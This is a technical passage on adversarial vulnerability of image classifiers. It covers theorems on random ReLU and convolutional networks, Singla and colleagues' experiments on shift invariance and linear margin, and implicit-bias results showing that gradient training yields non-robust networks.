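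Gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty of (ε/2)‖∇L‖_q to the loss, should have much the same effect. To first order, it is equivalent to training on an equal mix of clean images and images attacked with size ε. On CIFAR-10 at its original size, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared penalties on the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient with one-step and multi-step adversarial training. All gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and the average gradient norm predicted a network's vulnerability almost regardless of the training method.

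The first-order estimate still understates the effect of an adversarial perturbation, because on the 256×256 images the gradient at an image was on average only about half as large as the gradients around it.

Copying pixels is an artificial way to raise the dimension, so the team repeated the experiment with about 80,000 photographs from ImageNet. They merged similar classes to leave 12, and this time varied the dimension by shrinking the 256×256 images. Vulnerability again grew with d. But adversarial training achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on the shrunken copies, so the benefit of the extra detail outweighed the harm from the extra dimensions.

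### Theorems about random networks

A first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary could be wrong if the gradient changes before the perturbation reaches the boundary. Several theorems show that in random networks the gradient usually doesn't change enough to make the estimate wrong. They give the distance relative to ‖x‖₂, and the natural benchmark is ‖x‖₂/√d, which equals 1 for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 1.

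For a ReLU network without bias terms, the estimate is the same at every depth. The output satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, and a lemma in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) implies that ∇f(x) points in a uniformly random direction. The estimated distance, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂, is therefore ‖x‖₂ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between x and a random direction. Its median is 0.67‖x‖₂/√d, the same as for one neuron.

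Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the earliest of these theorems. They bounded the distance by Õ(‖x‖₂/√d), where the tilde means "up to logarithmic factors". (The abstract leaves out the tilde.) Their proof gives

‖x‖₂ · √(log d / d)

up to a constant. With ‖x‖₂ = √d, the output is very likely to be at most √(log d) in size. The gradient norm stays above some constant c at every point within √(log d)/c of x, so following the gradient for that distance changes the output by enough to flip its sign.

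Keeping the gradient above c is the hard part, because moving x can switch neurons off. Daniely and Schacham assumed that the depth is constant and that each layer's width is a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's. Under these assumptions, the neurons that remain active can still change the next layer's values in every direction.

Unlike the sphere and cube theorems in the previous section, this one holds for any distribution of inputs. It applies even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, because the vulnerability comes from the random weights.

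Bartlett and colleagues removed the requirement that layers shrink. The narrowest layer, counting the input, only has to be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. A single gradient step of order ‖x‖₂/√d then flips the sign of the output, though the constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth. They prove this by showing that the network is almost linear in a ball around x that contains the step.

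This still excluded networks whose width is exponential in d, and left open whether such extremely wide networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not. Their theorem sets no upper limit on width and covers almost all commonly used activation functions. They did this by proving near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is enough for a single gradient step.

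Some limit on depth is unavoidable because each random ReLU layer brings different inputs closer together. Two inputs at 90° to each other are at about 71° after one wide layer. Bartlett and colleagues proved that with at least d³ layers of suitable width (about 480 million layers for d = 784), the output is nearly constant over the sphere of inputs, with probability at least 0.9. The network then gives every input the same label, so no small perturbation changes it. Montanari and Wu point out that if a network gives each label to a substantial share of the sphere, the isoperimetric inequality guarantees adversarial examples at any depth, though a single gradient step may no longer find them.

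Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position, so they need separate proofs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covered ReLU networks of constant depth and any width, using an isoperimetric inequality for the rotations of d-dimensional space. Its bound on the distance to an adversarial example is larger than ‖x‖₂/√d, and the proof doesn't show how to find the perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* lowered the bound to order ‖x‖₂/√d for typical inputs and showed that one gradient step is enough, with probability at least 0.95. No better rate is possible in general, because a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of about that size.

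The 2026 theorem has more conditions, however. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU itself, and the number of channels can't rise too much from one layer to the next. Image networks often go from 3 colour channels to 64 in their first layer. Because the theorem's constants are unspecified, it's unclear whether the theorem covers such networks.

All the theorems in the table assume constant depth.

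| Theorem | Network | Condition on width | Distance, in units of ‖x‖₂/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, ReLU | each layer much narrower than the last | √(log d) |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, ReLU | less than exponential | constant |
| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, general activations | no upper limit | any factor that grows with d, however slowly |
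| *Existence of Adversarial Examples* | convolutional, ReLU | none | larger than constant |
| *Most Convolutional Networks* | convolutional, smooth activations | channels can't rise much | constant |

### What training changes

These theorems describe untrained networks, and training can move the boundary a long way. In the two-sphere dataset at d = 500, an untrained ReLU network's boundary would be about 0.67/√500 = 0.03 from a typical point on the inner sphere. In the trained network of Gilmer and colleagues, the attack had to move such a point six times as far, 0.18 on average, to reach an error.

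Daniely and Schacham also trained a few networks, with 2 to 8 layers, to separate odd MNIST digits from even ones, after rescaling the images to an l2 norm of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. That is roughly the distance their theorem suggests for random weights, but they tested only one input dimension, so the result gives little evidence of how the distance scales with d.

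Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. In the experiments with resized images, trained gradients only partly resembled random ones. The l1 norm of the gradient grew as √d after training, as it does for random weights. Random weights also imply that the ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm grows as √d, but in the trained networks it did not.

After about 50 passes through the enlarged CIFAR-10 data, the gradients on the training images were falling and no longer depended on d, even without regularisation, while those on test images rose and scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its initial gradients away from the training images. This is plausible, since the initial weights can persist through training in directions that the data do not occupy.

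The small gradients on training images don't show that the learned margin there is large or independent of d. The gradient of the loss is a sum of terms weighted by the probabilities that the network assigns to the wrong classes. As the network fits an image, those probabilities approach zero and so does the gradient, even if the decision boundary doesn't move.

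## Orthogonal data with an adjustable margin

Gilmer and colleagues kept the gap between their spheres at 0.3 in every experiment, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged images without measuring the margin between the classes. In 2021 Singla and colleagues built data with a linear margin they could set directly, allowing a closer comparison of margin and dimension. They wanted to explain why a convolutional network, which tends to give shifted copies of an image the same label, can be easier to attack than a fully connected one.

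### Two images with one dot each

Their simplest training set contains only the two dot images described earlier, each with a single pixel of +1 or −1 on a background of zeros. A fully connected network only has to tell these two images apart.

The convolutional network in this experiment has a harder task. It applies each filter at every position, wrapping around at the image's edges, and then averages the filter's outputs over all positions. A circular shift, which brings pixels that leave at one edge back in at the opposite edge, only reorders these outputs, so their average stays the same. The network therefore has to give all d positions of the white dot one label and all d positions of the black dot the other.

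Singla and colleagues first worked out what this requirement does to a linear classifier. Take an image x with mean brightness m. Over its d circular shifts, every pixel value visits every position once, so the average of the shifts is a uniform image with the value m everywhere. If all the shifts are on one side of a plane, their average is on that side too. A plane that separates all shifts of x₁ from all shifts of x₂ must therefore also separate the two uniform images, which are

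√d · |m₁ − m₂|

apart. The gap between the shifted classes can't be larger than this.

A classifier with equal weights attains the limit. If each weight is 1/√d, the weight vector has length 1 and the output for any shift of x is √d · m, so the outputs for the two classes differ by exactly √d · |m₁ − m₂|. The best linear classifier therefore uses only the mean brightness of the image. When each class has several images, the gap is between the brightest image of the darker class and the darkest image of the brighter class. If the two ranges of brightness overlap, no linear classifier can separate the shifted classes.

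The two dot images have mean brightnesses of 1/d and −1/d, so the shift requirement reduces the gap between them from 2 to √d · 2/d = 2/√d. The linear margin therefore falls from 1 to 1/√d, as in the earlier example.

### The boundary that wide networks learn

Singla and colleagues proved that certain infinitely wide neural networks learn a linear boundary on this problem, although neural networks in general don't have to. As the width of a network goes to infinity, training it by gradient descent on the squared error becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. A kernel k(z, x) measures the similarity of two inputs z and x, and the regression predicts the label of a new input z from its similarity to each training input.

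For a fully connected ReLU network with two layers and no bias terms, the kernel is

k(z, x) = (1/π) · [2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ],

where φ is the angle between z and x. The two dot images are x and −x, and for such a pair the regression assigns z to whichever training image has the larger kernel value. The angle between z and −x is π − φ, which has the same sine as φ, so the sine terms cancel when one kernel value is subtracted from the other:

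k(z, x) − k(z, −x) = 2 z·x.

The boundary is the plane z·x = 0. It is at distance ‖x‖ = 1 from the dot image, whatever d is.

The kernel for the convolutional network averages k over all pairs of patches, one from each image, where a patch is the group of q adjacent pixels that a filter covers. The sine terms cancel for every pair. Each pixel appears once in every position within a patch, so the remaining terms add up to

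K(z, x) − K(z, −x) = (2q/d²) · (sum of z's pixels) · (sum of x's pixels).

The label therefore depends only on the total brightness of z, and the boundary is the same equal-weight plane as in the linear case. This plane is a distance 1/√d from the dot image. The filter size q affects the strength of the output but not the position of the boundary.

The theorem covers two-layer networks without biases and a training pair of the form x and −x. It requires x to have nonzero mean brightness, since otherwise the convolutional kernel can't distinguish the two images. Singla and colleagues trained ordinary finite-width networks, which don't satisfy all the assumptions, and attacked them with a minimum-norm l2 attack starting from the training images. Fooling the fully connected network took a perturbation of length close to 1 at every image size, while fooling the convolutional network took one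 of length about 1/√d, as the theorem predicts.

These are the smallest perturbations implied by the two boundaries:

| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | erase the dot | darken every pixel by 1/d |
| l2 | 1 | 1/√d |
| l-infinity | 1 | 1/d |
| per pixel | 1/√d | 1/d |

In the workshop version, Singla and colleagues show adversarial images at d = 225. For the convolutional network, the predicted change is 0.004 at each pixel, with an l2 length of 0.067. They describe this change as imperceptible. For the fully connected network, the change has to remove the dot.

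Shift invariance doesn't require such a close boundary. The shifted dot images of opposite classes are still √2 apart, which permits a learned margin of 0.71. One rule that attains this margin, though it isn't from the paper, is to take the sign of the sum of the brightest and darkest pixel values. The sum is 1 for every white dot and −1 for every black dot. The smallest change that brings a white dot's sum to zero lowers the dot and one background pixel by 0.5 each, which has length 0.71 at any d. A small convolutional network with bias terms can attain the same margin. It needs one filter that responds to pixels above 0.29, another that responds to pixels below −0.29, and a final layer that subtracts the second filter's average response from the first's. The networks in the experiment were less robust because they learned a boundary based on mean brightness.

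The fully connected network serves as a partial control for the effect of input dimension. Its d rose as much as the convolutional network's, but its linear margin and the length of the perturbation both stayed at 1. In this problem, adding input coordinates is not enough to make a network easier to attack in l2.

For the convolutional network, as d rises, the number of shifted images grows, they span more dimensions, and the linear margin falls. Any of these changes could account for the shorter perturbations, so experiments on the dot images can't separate the effect of margin from that of dimension.

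### Random vectors and waves

Training a shift-invariant network is similar to training a fully connected network on every shifted copy of the data. It is unclear why the extra copies would make a network less robust, given the argument elsewhere that more data helps. Singla and colleagues considered whether the copies raise the intrinsic dimension of the data, which they measured as the number of dimensions the data span. To test this, they made two synthetic datasets with d = 2,000 and n orthogonal vectors in each class, where n was 50, 100 or 200.

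In one dataset, the vectors point in random directions. The n vectors of a class span n dimensions, but the shifts of a single vector span all 2,000.

The other dataset consists of waves, sin 2πkx and cos 2πkx, with whole-number frequencies k from 1 to n. Odd frequencies form one class and even frequencies the other. Shifting a wave by s gives

sin 2πk(x + s) = cos(2πks) sin 2πkx + sin(2πks) cos 2πkx,

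which is a combination of the sine and cosine already in the dataset. The shifted waves of a class therefore still span only n dimensions.

If a larger span makes networks less robust, the fully connected network should become less robust on both datasets as n rises. The convolutional network should be much less robust on the random vectors than on the waves, and most of all when n is small, because that is where the shifts enlarge the span most. The average l2 lengths of the adversarial perturbations were:

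| Data | Network | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors | convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

Singla and colleagues say that the results match the predictions. The main prediction does hold, since the convolutional network was far less robust than the fully connected network on the random vectors. But it was two to three times more robust on the waves, so shift invariance can help as well as harm.

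The details fit less well. The convolutional network's advantage on the waves over the random vectors was about eightfold at n = 50 and fourteenfold at n = 200, contrary to the prediction that it would be largest at small n. On the waves, this network was more robust at n = 200 than at n = 50, although the data spanned four times as many dimensions. On the random vectors, its adversarial perturbations shrank by 27% as n rose, although the shifted data spanned all 2,000 dimensions from the start.

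The linear margin doesn't explain the convolutional results either. Every wave has a mean brightness of zero, so by the theorem on shifts no linear classifier can separate the shifted classes. Almost certainly none can separate the shifted random vectors either, because with 50 or more vectors in each class, the two classes' ranges of mean brightness will overlap. The linear margin of the shifted data is therefore zero in both cases, but the measured perturbations differ by a factor of at least eight.

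The classes are also about equally far apart in both datasets. For vectors of length 1, the closest shifted waves of opposite classes are √2 apart, and a rough calculation for the random vectors gives about 1.3. The convolutional network presumably did well on the waves because shifting a signal doesn't change the strength of each frequency, which gives the network a nonlinear feature that separates the classes. No comparably simple feature separates two sets of random vectors.

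### A shared direction for each class

The third dataset was meant to separate the effect of the span from that of the margin. Singla and colleagues gave each class j a direction cⱼ that all its vectors share, and gave each vector a direction rᵢⱼ of its own. All these directions are random, orthogonal and of length 1. The i-th vector of class j is

xᵢⱼ = p·cⱼ + rᵢⱼ,

where p sets the strength of the shared part. Adding more vectors enlarges the span, but the difference p(c₁ − c₂) between the shared parts keeps the classes apart. They used only a fully connected network here, because they had no control over the margin once all the shifts were included.

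They give a lower bound of √2·p on the gap between the classes. At p = 0 this bound is zero, so it is uninformative. Their paper does not calculate the exact linear margin, which takes only a few more lines to find.

A point in the convex hull of class 1 has the form p·c₁ + Σ aᵢrᵢ₁, where the weights aᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. A point in the hull of class 2 is p·c₂ + Σ bᵢrᵢ₂, with the same conditions on the bᵢ. Because all the directions are orthogonal and of length 1, the squared distance between the two points is

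2p² + Σ aᵢ² + Σ bᵢ².

A sum of n squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal, and it is then 1/n. The closest points of the two hulls are therefore the class means, which are √(2p² + 2/n) apart. The linear margin is half of that:

√((p² + 1/n)/2).

The input dimension d doesn't appear in the formula, provided that there are enough coordinates for all the directions to be orthogonal.

At p = 0 the margin falls like 1/√n because the attacker can combine many small changes. With n = 200, the smallest perturbation that crosses the best plane reduces a vector's own component from 1 to 0.9975. It also changes the component along each of the other 399 directions by 0.0025, lowering it for directions in the vector's own class and raising it for those in the other class. The perturbation's length is only 0.05. This is essentially how an attacker crosses the brightness boundary in the dot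 problem, where the orthogonal vectors are the d possible positions of the dot.

The table compares the average perturbation that Singla and colleagues measured with the margin from the formula.

| n | | p = 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | measured | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.096 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.181 |
| | linear margin | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.122 | 0.173 | 0.235 |
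| 100 | measured | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.181 |
| | linear margin | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.158 | 0.224 |
| 200 | measured | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 0.170 |
| | linear margin | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.150 | 0.218 |

The two outer columns give the clearest comparison. At p = 0, raising n from 50 to 200 reduces the measured perturbation by 43% and the linear margin by 50%. At p = 0.3, the same fourfold increase in the span reduces the perturbation by 6% and the margin by 7%. This suggests that a larger span is not harmful in itself, because otherwise it should have reduced the perturbation by about as much in both columns.

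One can also change the margin while holding the span fixed. At n = 200, raising p from 0 to 0.3 makes the measured perturbation almost three times as long, although each class still spans 200 dimensions.

According to the formula, the shared direction starts to matter at p = 1/√n, where its contribution to the sum (p²) equals that of the separate directions (1/n). This value is 0.14 for n = 50 and 0.07 for n = 200. Below it, the margin and the measurements hardly change with p. The measurements start to rise clearly between 0.1 and 0.2 for n = 50, and between 0.05 and 0.1 for n = 200.

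Over all 18 cells, the correlation between the margin and the measured perturbation is 0.98. The measured perturbation is between 75% and 120% of the margin, with higher ratios at small p and lower ratios at large p. The formula therefore predicts the order of the results mostly correctly but overstates their range. Between the cells with the smallest and largest margins, the margin rises 4.7-fold and the measured perturbation 3-fold.

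The linear margin is exactly 0.100 both with n = 50 and p = 0 and with n = 100 and p = 0.1. The measured perturbations in these two cells are 0.106 and 0.094, so doubling the span at a fixed margin goes with a fall of 11%. At p = 0.2, the perturbation falls by 26% as n rises, twice as much as the margin does. So n may have some effect that the margin doesn't capture.

These differences could equally be noise. Singla and colleagues report no spread between training runs, and at n = 50 the perturbation drops from 0.108 to 0.096 as p rises from 0.02 to 0.05, although it should have grown slightly. The p = 0 column also repeats the earlier experiment on random vectors, but its values are 0.106, 0.080 and 0.060, compared with 0.113, 0.083 and 0.060 before. An 11% difference between two cells is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

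Seven of the 18 measured averages exceed the linear margin, giving ratios above 100%. If a plane labels all the vectors correctly, their average distance to it is at most half the distance between the class means, which equals the linear margin in this dataset. So either those networks' boundaries curve slightly away from the data, or the attack missed some shorter perturbations.

Class separation does not predict any of this. The distance between any two vectors of opposite classes is √(2 + 2p²), which rises only from 1.41 at p = 0 to 1.48 at p = 0.3 and doesn't depend on n. A nearest-neighbour classifier would keep its boundary at least 0.71 from every vector. The trained networks' boundaries were only between a quarter and a twelfth as far from the vectors as class separation allows. Later theorems about nearly orthogonal data show that gradient training can produce such a shortfall.

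### What the experiment varied

The input dimension was 2,000 in all of these synthetic experiments. Singla and colleagues conclude that the linear margin predicts robustness better than the dimension of the data does, but by this they mean the dimension of the data's span. They didn't test what happens when the same vectors have more coordinates. The formula implies that the linear margin would stay the same, but a trained network's boundary might be closer to the data.

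The span also equals the number of training vectors in each class, because each new vector adds a new direction. The fall from 0.106 to 0.060 at p = 0 could therefore be due to more dimensions or to more samples. Separating the two effects would require data in which several samples share the same directions, as in real images.

Codimension falls as n rises, because the two classes together span 2n dimensions. This leaves 1,900 dimensions unused at n = 50 and 1,600 at n = 200. At p = 0 the networks became much less robust as n rose, whereas they should have become slightly more robust if unused dimensions were the main cause of vulnerability. This is a weak test, however, because codimension changes by only 16%.

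Singla and colleagues asked whether shift invariance reduces robustness by raising the dimension of the data, and whether it does so because the margin shrinks. They answer both questions with a "tentative" yes. Their evidence about the margin comes from a fully connected network on data without shifts, and the shifted random vectors and waves have no linear margin. The dot images are the only case here in which a smaller linear margin explains the behaviour of a shift-invariant network.

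### Why the waves give different results

The fully connected network produced one result that is hard to explain. Random orthogonal vectors and waves should be the same problem for it if all the vectors have the same length, because a rotation or reflection of the input space can turn any set of n orthogonal vectors per class into any other without changing l2 distances. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) notes that when a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights is trained by stochastic gradient descent, rotating all the training inputs rotates the learned function with them. The perturbations for the two datasets should then have the same average length, apart from random variation between runs.

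The perturbations on the waves were longer by a factor of 1.14 at n = 50, 1.52 at n = 100 and 1.72 at n = 200.

One possible cause is a difference in the length of the vectors, but Singla and colleagues don't state the lengths for these two datasets. The random vectors probably had length 1, since they gave nearly the same results as the unit vectors of the third dataset at p = 0. A sine wave with amplitude 1, sampled at 2,000 points, has length 31.6. With waves of that length, the linear margin at n = 50 would be 3.2, about 25 times the measured perturbation, so the waves had probably been scaled down. A constant difference in length would also tend to change the perturbations by the same factor at every n, but the observed factor grows with n.

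The optimiser is a more plausible cause. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so its behaviour depends on how the data line up with the coordinate axes. According to Li and colleagues, reordering the coordinates does not affect training with Adam or the related method AdaGrad, but rotating them can. Singla and colleagues used Adam for some of their image experiments and stochastic gradient descent with momentum for others, but they do not say which optimiser or network they used for the synthetic data. If they used Adam, the two datasets were different problems for the fully connected network after all.

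For waves of length 1, the margin formula gives the same values as for random vectors at p = 0, so the margin halves between n = 50 and n = 200. The measured perturbation fell by only 20%, so its ratio to the linear margin rose from 1.3 to 2.1. The close match in the third dataset may depend on using random directions, or on the training method. Repeating both experiments with vectors of length 1, once with each optimiser, would show whether the optimiser is responsible. The difference is not puzzling for the convolutional network, because its filters depend on which pixels are adjacent, and rotating the input space doesn't preserve adjacency.

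### Shift invariance in image classifiers

Singla and colleagues (2021) also tested whether shift invariance goes with lower robustness in networks trained on real images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were about as accurate as shift-invariant ones and withstood attacks better. In the best-controlled comparison, MNIST networks differed only in the amount of circular padding. More padding raised the share of images that kept their label after a random shift from 18% to 98%, and the more shift-invariant networks were less robust. On larger datasets, AlexNet, fully connected networks and vision transformers were less shift-invariant than ResNets and lost accuracy more slowly under attack, but these networks also differ in design and often in accuracy without an attack. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes a trade-off between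 robustness to shifts and rotations and robustness to small changes in pixel values. More recent designs make transformers nearly shift-invariant. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), an attacker who chose the worst of a set of small shifts reduced the accuracy of such models by at most 2% in relative terms, compared with 14% and 25% for the baselines. That test covers only shifts, so it doesn't show whether the new designs are more or less vulnerable to small l2 perturbations.

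## Networks that learn less than the available margin

Singla and colleagues trained fully connected networks on orthogonal vectors, and the resulting decision boundaries were at most a quarter as far from the data as the class separation allowed. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that gradient training can cause such a shortfall even when a much more robust network of the same kind exists. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width and holds for any initial weights from which training fits the data.

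### Margin in parameter space

The training set has m points xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1. Each point has l2 norm √d, and the dot products between different points are small compared with d. Any two points are then about √(2d) apart, so a boundary could stay about 0.71√d from all of them. The network computes

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

and takes the label from the sign of N(x).

Many settings of the weights fit such data, and the tendency of a training method to end at particular ones is its *implicit bias*. Vardi and colleagues start from a theorem of Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) that describes this bias for the exponential loss, exp(−yᵢN(xᵢ)), and the similar logistic loss. Neither loss reaches zero at any finite weights. Once the network labels every training point correctly, the weights therefore keep growing without limit, but their direction settles. Write θ for the list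 of all weights and biases. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the direction of θ converges to one that meets the first-order optimality conditions of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Only the direction matters for robustness, because doubling θ multiplies N(x) by four and leaves its sign alone.

For a linear classifier without a bias, solving this problem maximises the distance from the data to the boundary, since a point with output 1 is 1/‖w‖ from it. In a network, θ also contains the second layer and the biases, so ‖θ‖ is no longer the rate at which the output changes with the input. Training favours large outputs from small weights, which means a large margin in parameter space, but the margin in input space can still be small.

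The first-order conditions are called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. A direction can satisfy them without being the best solution, so Vardi and colleagues had to prove their result for every direction that does. For this network the conditions give

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and can be any value from 0 to 1 exactly at the threshold. Each multiplier λᵢ is nonnegative, and is zero unless yᵢN(xᵢ) = 1. Every neuron's weight vector is therefore a combination of training points. If vⱼ > 0, positive-class points have plus signs and negative-class points have minus signs. If vⱼ < 0, the signs are reversed.

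### One perturbation for all the training points

These signs suggest the attack. Let

u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

Because the training points are nearly orthogonal, xᵢ·u is close to yᵢd, and so

wⱼ·u ≈ d vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢsᵢⱼ.

This has the same sign as vⱼ, so subtracting a multiple of u from an image lowers the input to every neuron that pushes the output up and raises the input to every neuron that pushes it down.

Vardi and colleagues show that the network's output on a positive training point is exactly 1, so the attack has to reduce the output by more than 1. They subtract u in two stages. The first stage brings every neuron with a negative output weight up to its threshold, in case it was inactive. Any further step increases these neurons' activations, and the second stage continues until they have lowered the output by 2. The neurons with positive output weights can't compensate, because their inputs have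 only fallen. The second stage is short because the neurons with negative output weights must have enough total weight to give the negative training points an output of −1.

Subtracting u/m changes the dot product with each training point by only about d/m. But the changes add up over all m points to about d, which is as large as the dot product of a point with itself. Since u has length about √(md), the perturbation has length of order

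√(md)/m = √(d/m).

The same vector flips the label of every training point when it is added to points in the negative class and subtracted from points in the positive class. It depends only on the data, so it also works against any other two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow reaches on the same data.

The robust network of Vardi and colleagues has one neuron for each training point. If the points are exactly orthogonal, neuron j has wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and vⱼ = yⱼ. Its input is 1 at xⱼ and −1 at every other training point. A perturbation shorter than √d/2 can't switch off the point's own neuron or switch on another, so it can't change the label. For points that are roughly orthogonal, with no dot product above d/2, the guaranteed radius is √d/8.

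Training doesn't produce this network because its biases add too much to ½‖θ‖², half the squared norm of the parameters. The table compares three networks that output exactly ±1 on 1,000 orthogonal points in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 points in each class. Vardi and colleagues compare the two that have a neuron for every point. The third merges the neurons of each class into one. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant doesn't change the network's output, so the table gives the smallest ½‖θ‖² that such rescaling allows.

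| Network | ½‖θ‖² | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, bias −1 | 1,002 | at least 15.8 |
| One neuron per point, no bias | 31.6 | 1.41 |
| One neuron per class, no bias | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The robust network needs about 700 times the squared weight of the least robust one. Without a bias, each training point sits exactly at the threshold of all the neurons belonging to other points, so a tiny change along each of the 500 opposite directions has an immediate effect. (Networks that meet the KKT conditions have small biases, so the two networks without biases only approximate what training finds.)

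The theorem assumes that m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different points. For orthogonal points, m can grow in proportion to d, and the perturbation then has constant length. For random points on the sphere, p is about √d up to logarithmic factors, which limits m to about √d, and the perturbation has length about d^(1/4). Both perturbations are much shorter than √d when d is large.

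The constants in the proof are loose. With classes of equal size, the bound is about 51√(d/m), which is below the robust network's √d/2 only when there are more than about 10,400 training points. Fitting that many orthogonal points under the theorem's conditions takes more than 31,000 dimensions. The evidence that the effect appears in smaller problems comes from experiments.

### More points than the theorem allows

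Vardi and colleagues drew random points on the sphere, gave them random labels, and varied the input dimension d from 100 to 1,000. The number of points ranged from d^0.5, where the theorem roughly applies, to d^1.5 (about 32 to 31,600 points at d = 1,000). They trained networks of width 1,000 until the exponential loss was below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps to compensate for the shrinking gradients.

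They then moved the training points along ±u until the labels changed. To allow for incomplete convergence, they built u from the points whose outputs were within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of each training set. They measured the shortest step that flipped the labels of all these points, and in every setting it was much shorter than √d. With m = d, the step was nearly the same for networks of widths from 100 to 8,000.

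The class separation remains wide even in the largest of these datasets. A rough calculation for 31,600 random points in 1,000 dimensions gives a distance of about 1.27√d between the closest points with opposite labels, which would permit a learned margin of about 20. No plane can separate random labels on that many points, so the linear margin is zero. The networks had to learn a nonlinear boundary, and the boundary they learned was still close to the data points.

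A corollary in the paper extends the theorem to large datasets if few enough points have an output of exactly ±1. It doesn't cover these experiments, because almost all the points had an output of ±1.

### Clusters and test points

Random labels contain no pattern to generalise, so these results concern only training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) replaces each point with a cluster and proves a similar theorem about new test points. The data form k clusters whose means have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal. The points in a cluster share one label and vary around the cluster's mean with standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. At σ = 1, a point is typically as far from its cluster's mean as that mean is from the origin.

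Given at least k ln²(d) training points, which makes it likely that every cluster is represented, any network that gradient flow converges to labels almost all new points correctly. Yet one perturbation along the signed sum of the cluster means flips almost all of them. Its length is of order

√(d/k)

when each class has a fixed share of the clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases is just as accurate on new points, and flipping its labels takes more than √d/8. When the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, a nearest-neighbour classifier also withstands perturbations of order √d.

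The robust and trained networks differ in how many directions they respond to near a given point. In the robust network, only one neuron is active there, so only the direction of one cluster matters. The trained network responds to all k directions, much as a linear classifier does, so an attacker can combine a small change in each.

Many training points here share a direction, unlike in Singla and colleagues' data. The bound depends on the number of clusters k but not on the number of training points n, so drawing more points from the same clusters doesn't remove the vulnerability. The theorem stops applying if n grows faster than any power of d.

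The perturbation size √(d/k) divided by the data norm √d is 1/√k. For a fixed number of clusters k, this ratio is the same in any dimension d large enough to hold them. Dimension affects the ratio indirectly, by limiting how many nearly orthogonal clusters fit.

The proof limits the number of clusters, k, much more tightly than geometry does. With exactly orthogonal means and σ = 1/√d, its condition allows 9 clusters at d = 3,072 and 309 at d = 150,528. With σ = 1, even two clusters require d to be about 1.4 million. Like the earlier theorem, the proof describes how the perturbation scales but doesn't predict its size in ordinary networks.

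### The exact size, and an activation that avoids the failure

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated the size exactly for two simple classifiers. They use orthogonal clusters with means of norm 1, so distances are relative to the data norm. One classifier has a neuron for each class, pointing along the average of that class's cluster means, and the other has a neuron for each cluster. Both label clean data correctly when the clusters are tight enough.

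For the classifier built on class averages, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class of a typical point has length 1/√k. If the classes have equal numbers of clusters, this is exactly the linear margin of the cluster means. This match helps explain why the linear margin predicted the results on random orthogonal vectors so well. ReLU networks can bend their boundaries around each cluster, but after training they are little more robust than a linear classifier.

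These are the l2 lengths for data of norm √d:

| Number of clusters | Relative size | l2 at d = 3,072 | l2 at d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 17.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.8 | 12 |
| d (the most that fit) | 1/√d | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the class separation | 0.71 | 39 | 274 |

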